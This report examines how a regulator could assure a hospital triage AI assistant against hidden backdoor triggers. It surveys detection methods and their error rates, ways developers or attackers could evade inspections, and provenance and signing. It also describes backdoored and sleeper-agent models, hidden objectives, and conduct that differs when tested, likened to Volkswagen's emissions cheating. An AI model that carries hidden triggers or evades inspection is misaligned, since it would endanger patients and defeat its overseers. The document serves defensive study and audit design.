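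The most damaging criticism of safety cases is that they are prone to confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. Hawkins names the engineer Nancy Leveson as probably the most prominent critic on this point. The standard example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper care. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

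Hawkins responds by requiring the engineer to look for two kinds of challenge after each step of the argument, before starting the next. A *rebuttal* is evidence that the claim is false, such as a heart attack patient whom the assistant put in the queue for minor injuries. An *undercutting* challenge shows that the evidence may not support the claim, for example because all the test records came from another hospital. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case.

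That is a sensible answer, but there is little proof that it works. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases, but in *Safety Cases* they accept that the worry about bias is credible and call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They add that most other safety activities also lack such evidence.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wants AI companies to publish risk reports instead of safety cases. These reports would compile the evidence about current risks, whether reassuring or worrying. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he predicts that emphasising safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. He would still let developers include a safety case in the report, where others could criticise it. Anthropic's first risk report was 104 pages long, and the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling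 Policy v3* suggests adding a section on "Risks Not Considered" to future ones. A regulator could ask the triage maker to list the risks it has not considered.

Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases as AI researchers have used them, mostly as justifications written after the model is finished. In their comparison, aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because test flights did not crash. The triage maker would struggle to work this way because it starts from someone else's finished model. It can still use the safety case to guide the parts it does design, such as what the hospital does when a rating looks wrong.

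### Combining weak evidence

A maker may have clean tests, a clean scan of the weights and good records, none of which is convincing alone. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) combine independent lines of evidence by multiplying the doubt left by each. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

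The rule fails when both lines can be wrong for the same reason. Two lines that each give 49% confidence would give 74% together if independent, but the true figure could be anything from 49%, if they remove the same doubts, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider an assessor who is only 90% sure that the testing and the static analysis are independent. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. This is too pessimistic, because learning that the second method overlaps with the first does not weaken the evidence from the first. Their formula for complete overlap gives a better minimum, the confidence from the stronger line alone, which here is 95%.

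Bloomfield and Littlewood quantify partial overlap with an example in which each line of evidence gives 90% confidence if its assumption holds, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false.

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from both lines |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81%, the same as from one line |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as rare as if they were independent) | 89.1% |

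The assumptions behind a real safety claim are probably not independent. An auditor who learns that the test records did not represent real patients has reason to suspect that the maker has misunderstood other things too.

Shared blind spots also limit how much extra inspection methods can help. Suppose three methods each miss half of all hidden triggers. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only one trigger in eight. But suppose none of them can detect 30% of triggers, perhaps because their designers all practised on fixed phrases. Even if their misses on the remaining triggers are independent, all three will miss about 32% of the total, and adding more methods with the same weakness cannot bring that below 30%.

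Adding claims to a safety argument can lower confidence in its conclusion if all of them must be true. With 90% confidence in each of five independent claims, confidence that all five are true is only 59%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of an argument of this type about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and predicts that high confidence will be very hard to reach. It suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help.

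These calculations are better for exploring "what if" questions than for setting a pass mark. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results when working safety engineers use it. An auditor can get much of the benefit without numbers by asking the maker to describe a trigger that two of its checks would both miss. The maker of the triage assistant could easily describe one, such as a combination of age, diagnosis and weekday, which would be rare in the test records and which a scan for phrases would not detect. The same combination would be much less likely to mislead a nurse who assesses the patient without seeing the rating.

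## Inspecting the model's internals for hidden triggers

To make a search claim, the triage maker needs an inspection method and figures for how often that method is right. The maker holds the weights, so it can also examine the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally while it reads a record. The main methods look for different traces, and none is certain to find every backdoor.

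| Method | What the inspector needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights and, usually, the harmful output to look for | A short trigger with a strong effect |
| Search for memorised data | The weights | The attacker used poisoned examples, and the model memorised some of them |
| Probe | Activations, and labelled examples to fit the probe | The trigger appears in the inputs that the probe reads |
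| Comparison with another model | The weights of both models | The other model is clean and has the same design |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The suspect's activations, a public model, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | The public model is clean, and the test prompts include something close to the trigger |

### Reconstructing the trigger

In trigger reconstruction, the inspector chooses a harmful output, such as "non-urgent" for a patient with a heart attack, and a program adjusts the input step by step until the model produces it. If the same short addition produces that output on nearly every record, it is a candidate trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls this arguably the most successful approach in the contests that IARPA's programme ran.

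Reconstruction is harder for text than for images because a program can change a pixel slightly and see whether that helps, but it can only swap one word for another. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the inspector often does not know the harmful output, and that searching for the trigger and output together tends not to settle on an answer. A scanner called BAIT avoids this by searching only for the attacker's output. It supplies the first token of a possible output and checks whether the model then produces the same text whatever the prompt. This suits backdoors with a long fixed response, but it would not help much with a triage rating because the output is too short.

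Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are even harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do so in models whose harmful action they already knew. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The largest test of reconstruction is the benchmark *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, ICML 2026), which contains about 800 language models with planted backdoors, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The inspector in this test has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. The triage maker is in the same position if the official release of its base model already contained the backdoor.

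Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get harmful answers without using the backdoor. A cruder method did better by trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time on about 150 prompts and ranking them by how often the harmful behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. These figures overstate how well the method would find an unknown trigger, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted each token in the position the backdoor required. In one model where the trigger ranked first, 97% of random tokens also produced the harmful output, so its rank was not evidence that it was the trigger.

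Hughes and colleagues also describe a method that measures how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. The method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The ICML abstract, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoors.

Hughes and colleagues argue that an inspector must know the harmful behaviour in advance, because ordinary models respond conditionally to countless phrases. Answering in Spanish when told to, for example, is mechanically similar to a backdoor. The maker of the triage system has an advantage over the auditor of a general chatbot because it knows the harm to look for is understated urgency. It could try each of 100,000 tokens on 150 records. These 15 million runs are feasible when each answer is one word, but they would cover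 only triggers that a single token can set off.

### Searching for memorised poisoned data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the list of possible triggers by getting the model to repeat its training data. Language models memorise some of that data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts the model with the markers that structure a chat, collects the output and picks out suspicious fragments.

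The scanner then scores each fragment by its effect on the model. Attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next word. When the prompt contains a real trigger, the model's attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much more predictable. Microsoft also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact phrase.

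According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a scanner for hidden triggers detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. When the harmful output varied, as with insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

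This scanner suits backdoors in which a planted phrase always leads to the same wrong rating. The maker should scan both the model it downloaded and its own version, because later training may have overwritten the memorised examples. A trigger that arose by accident has no poisoned examples to find. Some planted backdoors also leave little memorised data. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) searched for memorised data in a model they had poisoned, one output in 512 was related to the backdoor.

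### Probes on internal activity

A probe turns a model's activations into a score. To build the simplest kind, the inspector takes the difference between the average activations on inputs that set off the backdoor and the average on inputs that do not. This difference is a direction, and a new input's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

Reese and colleagues tested such probes on backdoors in 40 language models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random input with an active backdoor scores higher than a random input without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The median for the best layer of each model was 0.993. The average was 0.998 when training had placed the harmful response immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later.

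The testers had to know the triggers to fit these probes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that researchers fitted without that knowledge, using generic pairs of contrasting statements, and that scored above 0.99 on sleeper-agent models. Even a probe of this kind reacts only when the trigger is in the input. Before sale, it would therefore miss the trigger just as a behavioural test would, because the maker's 10,000 old records do not contain the phrase. A probe is most useful when the phrase is present but its effect is too weak or irregular to stand out among ordinary errors.

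A high score also does not show that the probe has found the cause of the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when triggered. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

### Comparing the suspect with another model

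An inspector who has the original model can examine how the suspect model differs from it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of doing this on the same backdoored 4-billion-parameter models. The most successful version subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's, extracts the main directions of change, and translates each direction into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. For a backdoor that makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should rank high. This version put a revealing word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

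The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real inspector would have to notice it in long lists of words. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were side effects of ordinary training.

How well the comparison works also depends on what the attacker did to evade it. One precaution hid backdoors from comparisons of outputs and activations but not from comparisons of weights, and another did the reverse, so no single method worked against both.

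The value of a comparison to the triage maker depends on where the tampering happened. If someone altered a well-known model and re-uploaded it, the maker can compare its download with the official release. If the official release already contained the backdoor, comparing the finished assistant with the download shows only what the maker's own fine-tuning changed.

Haselhorst and colleagues' *activation-matched fine-tuning* (September 2026) is meant for inspectors who lack the original model. The inspector takes a public model assumed to be clean, possibly from another family, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts do not contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The inspector then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for topics on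 which their activations still differ.

In one test, the trigger was an expression of obsessive love for Harry Potter. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and the Harry Potter group scored about six standard deviations above the average. Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant groups well above chance. It did much worse on political censorship in released Chinese models, and neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten for the DeepSeek model. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string unlike any ordinary prompt. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

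The method ranks groups, so some group will come top even for a clean model. An inspector would first have to run it on many clean models to learn how large a difference is normal. The team also included a few of the 518 groups because it expected any large collection to contain prompts close to a trigger. To meet that expectation, the triage maker would need test records from the clinic whose stock line is the trigger, or from one that writes similar letters.

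### Results from blind contests

TrojAI's contests are the best evidence on how detectors perform outside their developers' laboratories. Teams submitted software, and government testers ran it on models the teams had not seen. In a 2024 round on language models, the best entries from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly. The testers then ran these four entries on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, detectors did only slightly worse on weak backdoors. But the triage maker's fine-tuning may have weakened its trigger, so the maker cannot assume that figures for strong backdoors apply.

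Reese and colleagues also report that methods that look for statistical oddities in the weights were fast but became much less effective on large models. Detectors tended to fit the peculiarities of one contest round and did worse on others. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters.

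False alarms persisted, partly because clean models learn accidental shortcuts that detectors flag as backdoors. Some of these alarms would be useful to a hospital, because a model that underrates patients whenever a certain clinic's letterhead appears needs fixing even if nobody tampered with it.

Contests between human auditors test more broadly for hidden objectives of any kind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues had several teams investigate a model with a hidden objective, without telling them what the objective was. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the training data. The teams differed in both tools and data, so the comparison does not show how much the tools contributed. The triage maker can get the tools but not the original training data.

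Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, used a similar set-up in which an AI auditor read samples of another model's outputs. The auditor reported a hidden policy in 10 of 10 runs on the altered model, but also in 9 of 10 on the clean one, so its verdict was almost useless for telling them apart. When they asked what the trigger was, the auditor named the right one in 9 of 10 runs on the altered model and in none on the clean one. The study covered only one model of each kind, but it suggests that regulators should ask inspectors for a specific trigger that someone can test.

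### What a scan result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models like the triage assistant's contain a hidden trigger, and that a scan detects 70% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 such models, 100 have a trigger, and the scan flags 70 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 models without one. Only 70 of the 565 flagged models, about 12%, have a trigger. Of the 9,435 models that pass, 30 have one, or about 0.3%.

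In general, if p is the probability of a trigger before the scan, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean scan is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

and after a flag it is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

| Attacker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after a clean scan | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 5% | 0.32% | 12.4% |
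| Careful | 10% | 5% | 0.95% | 2.0% |

Against the careful attacker, a clean scan lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.95%, so the maker learns almost nothing. The 10% is an assumption, but experiments make a large fall plausible. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained their Harry Potter backdoor to evade their own method, the relevant group dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th. They point out that the backdoor also became less reliable, working on at most 48% of trigger inputs. That is less reassuring in a hospital, because the group ranked 31st when the backdoor worked 48% of the time, and an inspector who read only the top ten would have missed it.

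Evading inspection can also weaken the backdoor and damage the model. Hughes and colleagues tried to plant backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary inputs. Those meant to disable refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% for ordinary backdoors, and the largest models in this test lost much of their general ability. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers still worked in several smaller models.

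The value of a clean scan depends mostly on the detection rate, and the value of a flag mostly on the false-alarm rate. With the Microsoft scanner's 88% detection rate and the same 1% starting probability, a clean scan lowers the probability of a hidden trigger to between 0.12% and 0.16% for any false-alarm rate from zero to 21%. A flag raises it to 47% if the false-alarm rate is 1%, but only to 4% if that rate is 21%. A regulator who plans to reject flagged models therefore needs the scanner tested on many more than 13 clean models.

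A 12% suspicion of a hidden trigger is too weak to reject a product on but strong enough to justify more work. The maker can quickly test a phrase on old records if the scan identifies one, but has no obvious next step if the scan gives only a score.

### Measuring the inspector

An inspector's published error rates come from other models and other triggers. A regulator can get more relevant figures by having an independent laboratory plant known triggers in copies of a similar model and mix them with clean copies. The inspector then examines all the copies without knowing which ones contain triggers. AISLE's altered models were cheap to make, so about a hundred copies should be affordable.

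The clean copies need the same training as the altered ones apart from the harmful answers, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls. Otherwise the inspector may detect only that someone retrained the model. The clean copies should also come from a different source than the suspect model, since copies of the suspect model would inherit any trigger it already has.

If the inspector examines 59 clean copies and raises no false alarm, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. If the inspector finds 42 of 60 planted triggers, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 80%. The planted triggers should include exact phrases, conditions defined by meaning, weak triggers that work one time in five, and triggers designed by people who know the inspector's method and try to defeat it. The laboratory should report a separate detection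 rate for each kind, because an average of 70% could combine 95% on phrases with 10% on everything else.

The inspector must set the score that counts as a flag before it sees the suspect model, or it will be tempted to explain away an inconvenient score. It can inspect the model in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. An open-weight base model is already public, but the enclave protects the maker's own fine-tuned weights and keeps the laboratory's test triggers from the maker. The inspector publishes the result even if it missed most of the planted triggers, because a regulator who sees only successful trials will overestimate the detection rate.

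### Whether a developer can game the inspection

The voluntary trials that Seth and Sankarapu propose share several of these features. Their protocol has six parts:

1. The developer makes a claim that a verifier can check, of the form "the model reliably does X in context C".
2. It supports the claim with a probe, with an experiment that disables parts of the model to see which ones the behaviour depends on, and with a comparison from before and after safety training.
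3. An independent body sets minimum scores in advance, including an AUROC of 0.95 for the probe.
4. A verifier repeats the work in a secure enclave.
5. The computing budget is fixed beforehand, for example at one day on one high-end chip.
6. The verifier publishes the outcome, including any failure.

A developer could train the model to satisfy the probe. The probe would then find a clear internal signal for refusing dangerous requests, while something else determined what the model does in use. Seth and Sankarapu accept this risk but argue that three kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one. There is some support for this. *LLM Forensics* shows why a probe needs a check on what controls the behaviour, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a precaution against one kind of comparison left the backdoor detectable by another.

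The reply is weaker against a developer who tries to defeat all three tests at once. Under the protocol, the developer knows the minimum scores, and the verifier reruns the developer's published code. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) warns that developers can train models against published detection methods, and recommends rotating the tests and keeping some secret. The verifier should therefore build its own probes and keep its test triggers secret until it retires them, but publish its error rates immediately.

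A more basic problem is that a backdoored model can pass the protocol without any gaming. Suppose the triage maker claims that its assistant reliably rates heart attacks as urgent in Hospital A's records. The claim is true of every record without the trigger phrase. A probe would find the signal for urgency, disabling the right components would damage the ratings, and the comparison would show that the signal strengthened during the maker's training. But this evidence only covers how the assistant works when the phrase is absent. To provide evidence about triggers, the protocol also needs a search for them, with a detection rate that the verifier has measured on deliberately planted triggers.

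Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small versions of the disabling experiment are feasible in enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full protocol is infeasible for models with more than about 400 billion. The protocol could therefore be used on many hospital products before it could be used on the largest general models.

Any measured detection rate may also go out of date. Inspecting a model's internals relies on representations that people can understand, one of the properties that AISI warns may not last. In *Loss of Oversight*, the full report on AISI's expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, including new designs in which models reason or store memories in forms that people cannot read.

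Taylor's (2026) summary of *Loss of Oversight* describes white-box methods as a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced techniques remain experimental. Taylor adds that isolated backdoors are usually much harder to catch than misbehaviour that the model has some awareness of. *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers track and disclose changes in the properties that oversight depends on. A regulator could respond to such a disclosure by repeating the trials with planted triggers and refusing scans that rely on the old detection rate until the new figures are available.

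## Demanding records of how the model was made

An inspection may leave a regulator unsure whether the triage assistant has a hidden trigger, so the regulator can also ask for the model's *provenance*, the record of what went into it, who built it and what they changed. Provenance can rule out some of the ways a trigger could have got in and help investigators know where to look after a failure, but it cannot show that a model is free of triggers.

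### Records from each stage

| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and filters | Text from a source that investigators later find to be poisoned, or a filter that someone switched off | Poison that looks like ordinary text, from a source nobody suspects |
| Training code and settings | A training stage that the developer did not declare | Poisoned data that honest code processed |
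| Access and approval logs | An employee who changed data or weights without permission | An outsider who poisoned a public website |
| Intermediate versions | A sudden change between two versions, as when someone swaps in another model | A trigger that the model learned gradually from poisoned data |
| Fine-tuning steps | Extra data or training added after the base model's release | A trigger already in the base model |
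| Signatures on the tested and released files | A change made after testing | Anything already in the tested file |

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary list of what a "bill of materials" for AI, a kind of ingredient list, should contain. It includes the model's producer, the model it was fine-tuned from, if any, and a *hash* of the model file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if even one character of the file changes. Most entries other than the hash are only statements by whoever wrote the bill of materials. Sharif notes in a draft internet specification that two common formats for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it.

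Under the name "infrastructure security", Banerjee and Aarne explain how developers of the most advanced models could produce and protect these records. For each web document, the developer would keep the address and the time of download. For each machine-written example, the developer would record which model wrote it, because a model can pass on traits to another model through text that looks harmless, especially if both were built from the same base. The developer would log every filter and change it applies to the data, and store the data on media that nobody can overwrite.

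More than one person would have to approve changing a dataset or releasing a model, and someone independent would check that the released model matches the approved version. These controls are weaker against senior executives, who can often override them. Filters need protection too, since an insider could replace a good filter with a bad one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly planting known malicious samples to see whether the filters still catch them.

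Banerjee and Aarne would ideally save the model at every training step, but they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the weights alone from 100,000 steps would fill 1.4 petabytes. A developer could instead save a hash of every step, which needs about 3 megabytes in total, and keep the full model only every thousandth step, which needs 1.4 terabytes. An auditor could then check that the saved versions are the original ones and scan them to estimate when a trigger appeared.

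Training also uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights. The record should show where they came from, since Goldwasser and colleagues inserted their white-box backdoor by tampering only with these numbers. Logging the numbers would not expose the tampering, because the tampered numbers also look random. The developer would have to generate them from a public number that it could not choose, such as the result of a later lottery draw.

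### Searching the training data

Banerjee and Aarne call checking the data itself "data auditing". It includes filtering out poisoned text, looking for hidden patterns and tracing a behaviour back to the examples that produced it. They consider these methods badly underdeveloped, and calculate how accurate a filter would have to be.

The calculation assumes a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training text. It also assumes that 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each are enough for a backdoor, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who gets 250,000 of them into the collected text can expect 250 to survive. Those 250,000 documents would make up 0.00029% of the text. The attacker needs 25,000 if the filter catches 99%.

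The assumed model is almost 400 times larger than any in that experiment, so the exact numbers mean little. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean text would discard a trillion tokens.

Reviewers may not recognise some poisoned data even when they read it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects such data.

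They think it may be easier to search for examples that would teach a particular harmful behaviour. The maker of the triage model could list every fine-tuning record that labels a patient with chest pain as non-urgent, and ask a doctor to read them. A review of the training data also flagged poisoned examples behind the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied, which audits of the outputs alone had largely missed.

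### Signatures and tamper-evident logs

A hospital needs to know that the file it installs is the one the laboratory tested. With model signing, the developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files have not changed since they were signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format in which one signature can cover the weights, settings and datasets together. The format also accepts keys that nobody has vouched for, so an auditor must confirm separately whose key it is.

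Model signing is already in use. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF, the foundation behind the standard, has also worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle. But a signature protects a hospital only if the hospital checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures on download is still a manual step.

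Every change to a model also needs a new signature, including the compression developers use to make models run on cheaper machines. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. The missing details were often minor. When they supplied two omitted settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

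Without such a check, a signature on a compressed model shows only who published it. A dishonest converter can add a backdoor and still give the result a valid signature. Repeating the compression would expose this backdoor, but not one already in the original model. The triage maker should therefore finish all compression before testing and sign the exact file it tested.

A *tamper-evident log* makes changes to a series of records detectable, as a signature does for a file. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry must also alter all the later ones. If the developer regularly publishes the latest hash somewhere it does not control, outsiders can detect the change. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends logging hashes of the training data before training starts, so that the developer cannot later substitute a cleaner dataset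 undetected.

### False records and proofs of training

A log cannot stop a developer from entering a false record. A developer could log a clean dataset and train on a poisoned one. Researchers have proposed several ways to prove that a model was trained on the stated data.

In *proof-of-learning*, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some stretches of training and compares the results. But *SciCheck* (2026) reports that later research showed an attacker can forge records that pass this check using less computation than honest training.

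In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a program that runs alongside training, records a fingerprint of the model and the data at every update, and repeats a random sample of updates to check them. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest they tried, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. They report that repeating only 1% of updates detects undeclared data with near certainty when there is enough of it to poison a model.

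Liu and Sharma's tests spread the undeclared data evenly through training. If 250 poisoned documents fall in 250 different updates, and each update has a 1% chance of being repeated, the chance of repeating at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If a dishonest trainer packs the documents into ten updates, the chance is under 10%, although a backdoor planted so abruptly might not last. Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify the checking program, which in their practical version runs on the trainer's own machines. This is a strong assumption if the regulator suspects the trainer of sabotage.

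A *zero-knowledge proof* instead uses mathematics to let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take one data-centre chip one to three days, which the triage maker might be able to afford. Proving the original training is not yet feasible. Secure hardware can certify the computation much faster, but the regulator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

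*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by proving a test result instead of the whole training run. The developer first commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test inputs, and the developer proves how the committed model scored. This prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the test or substituting a different model. However, it is still a behavioural test, so it cannot rule out hidden triggers.

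*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. If an outsider poisoned a website and the developer honestly declared it as a source, every proof of training would be valid and the model would still have a backdoor. Investigators could at least use the proofs to identify the right dataset to search.

### Trade secrets and small developers

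Developers often treat their training data and filters as trade secrets. They can still publish a hash of a dataset, which reveals practically nothing about its contents, and later show the same dataset to an auditor in confidence. Keeping filters secret also helps safety, because attackers who know how a filter works can write poisoned data that gets past it. A regulator should therefore have its own staff or on-site evaluators examine the filters rather than require developers to publish them.

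Cryptography may eventually allow audits without access to the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights and auditors can later request calculations on them. After an incident at the hospital, for example, an auditor could ask how many training documents contain the suspected phrase. The developer would return the count with a proof, without showing the auditor the documents.

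The burden on small developers is a stronger objection. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures would significantly reduce productivity, and they limit their proposals to frontier developers. Someone who fine-tunes models alone cannot have a second person approve each change. But almost anyone can name the base model, list the data sources, keep the training script and publish a hash.

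A legal duty to keep full records might also lead some open-weight developers to stop publishing models, since they earn nothing from a hospital's download. It seems better to put the duty on the company that sells the medical product, because that company can choose a well-documented base model.

### The triage maker's options

The triage maker's records start when it downloaded the model. It should first check that the file's hash matches the official release's, which takes minutes and rules out tampering by anyone who re-uploaded the model. The official release may still contain a trigger, and the maker has four ways to deal with that.

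A regulator can ask the developer for records of how the model was made, but it has little leverage over a company that gives its model away. Much larger buyers are also poorly prepared to make such demands. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found that the US Department of Defense's main guidance for buying software has weak or no coverage of training data governance and model tracing. Asking takes almost no effort, however, and a refusal is useful information.

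The maker can switch to a supplier that practises what Liu and Sharma call "open training", which means publishing the data and the training procedure as well as the weights. The maker could then search the data for suspicious medical text before sale and for the trigger phrase after an incident. But the new model might be less accurate. If it raised the ordinary error rate from 2% to 3%, it would cause 100 more errors per 10,000 patients, whereas a 1% chance of a trigger that appears in 5% of records means an expected 5 errors per 10,000. That average understates the danger from an attacker who chooses the victims, but a hospital still should not accept a much worse model to get better training records.

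Retraining from scratch would give the maker complete records, but by a common rule of thumb, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would occupy a thousand high-end chips for two to three weeks. If the text came from the web, the maker would also have to filter it. A much smaller model trained only on the maker's own emergency cases might be good enough, since the assistant has only a few possible answers. Doctors could then review the most suspicious examples.

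The cheapest option is to keep the model and make a narrower claim. The maker would state that it does not know how the base model was trained, document its own work from the download onward, and rely on rate and containment claims for the hospital. *ETSI's Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, appears to allow this. AI News reports that the standard requires an operator using a poorly documented model to justify the choice and record the risks. A regulator could accept such a justification if a nurse assesses every patient without seeing the rating, but insist on a better-documented model if the rating alone decides who waits.

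## How regulators handled cars, implants and voting machines that could mislead inspectors

Regulators of older products have also approved things that looked better under inspection than they were. Volkswagen's cars detected when they were being tested for emissions. The French implant maker PIP hid its raw material from auditors. Some American voting machines gave auditors nothing to check, and the Chinese company Huawei could not show that the software its British inspectors read was the same software running in telephone networks. Some of the remedies would help more than others with the triage assistant.

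### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software turned on full emissions controls only during official tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the inputs the software used to detect a test: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. The trigger for the excess emissions was the absence of a test, so no number of laboratory tests would have exposed them.

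Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the problem by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, far exceeded the emissions limit. After the results appeared in 2014, Californian and federal regulators spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, when the regulators would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

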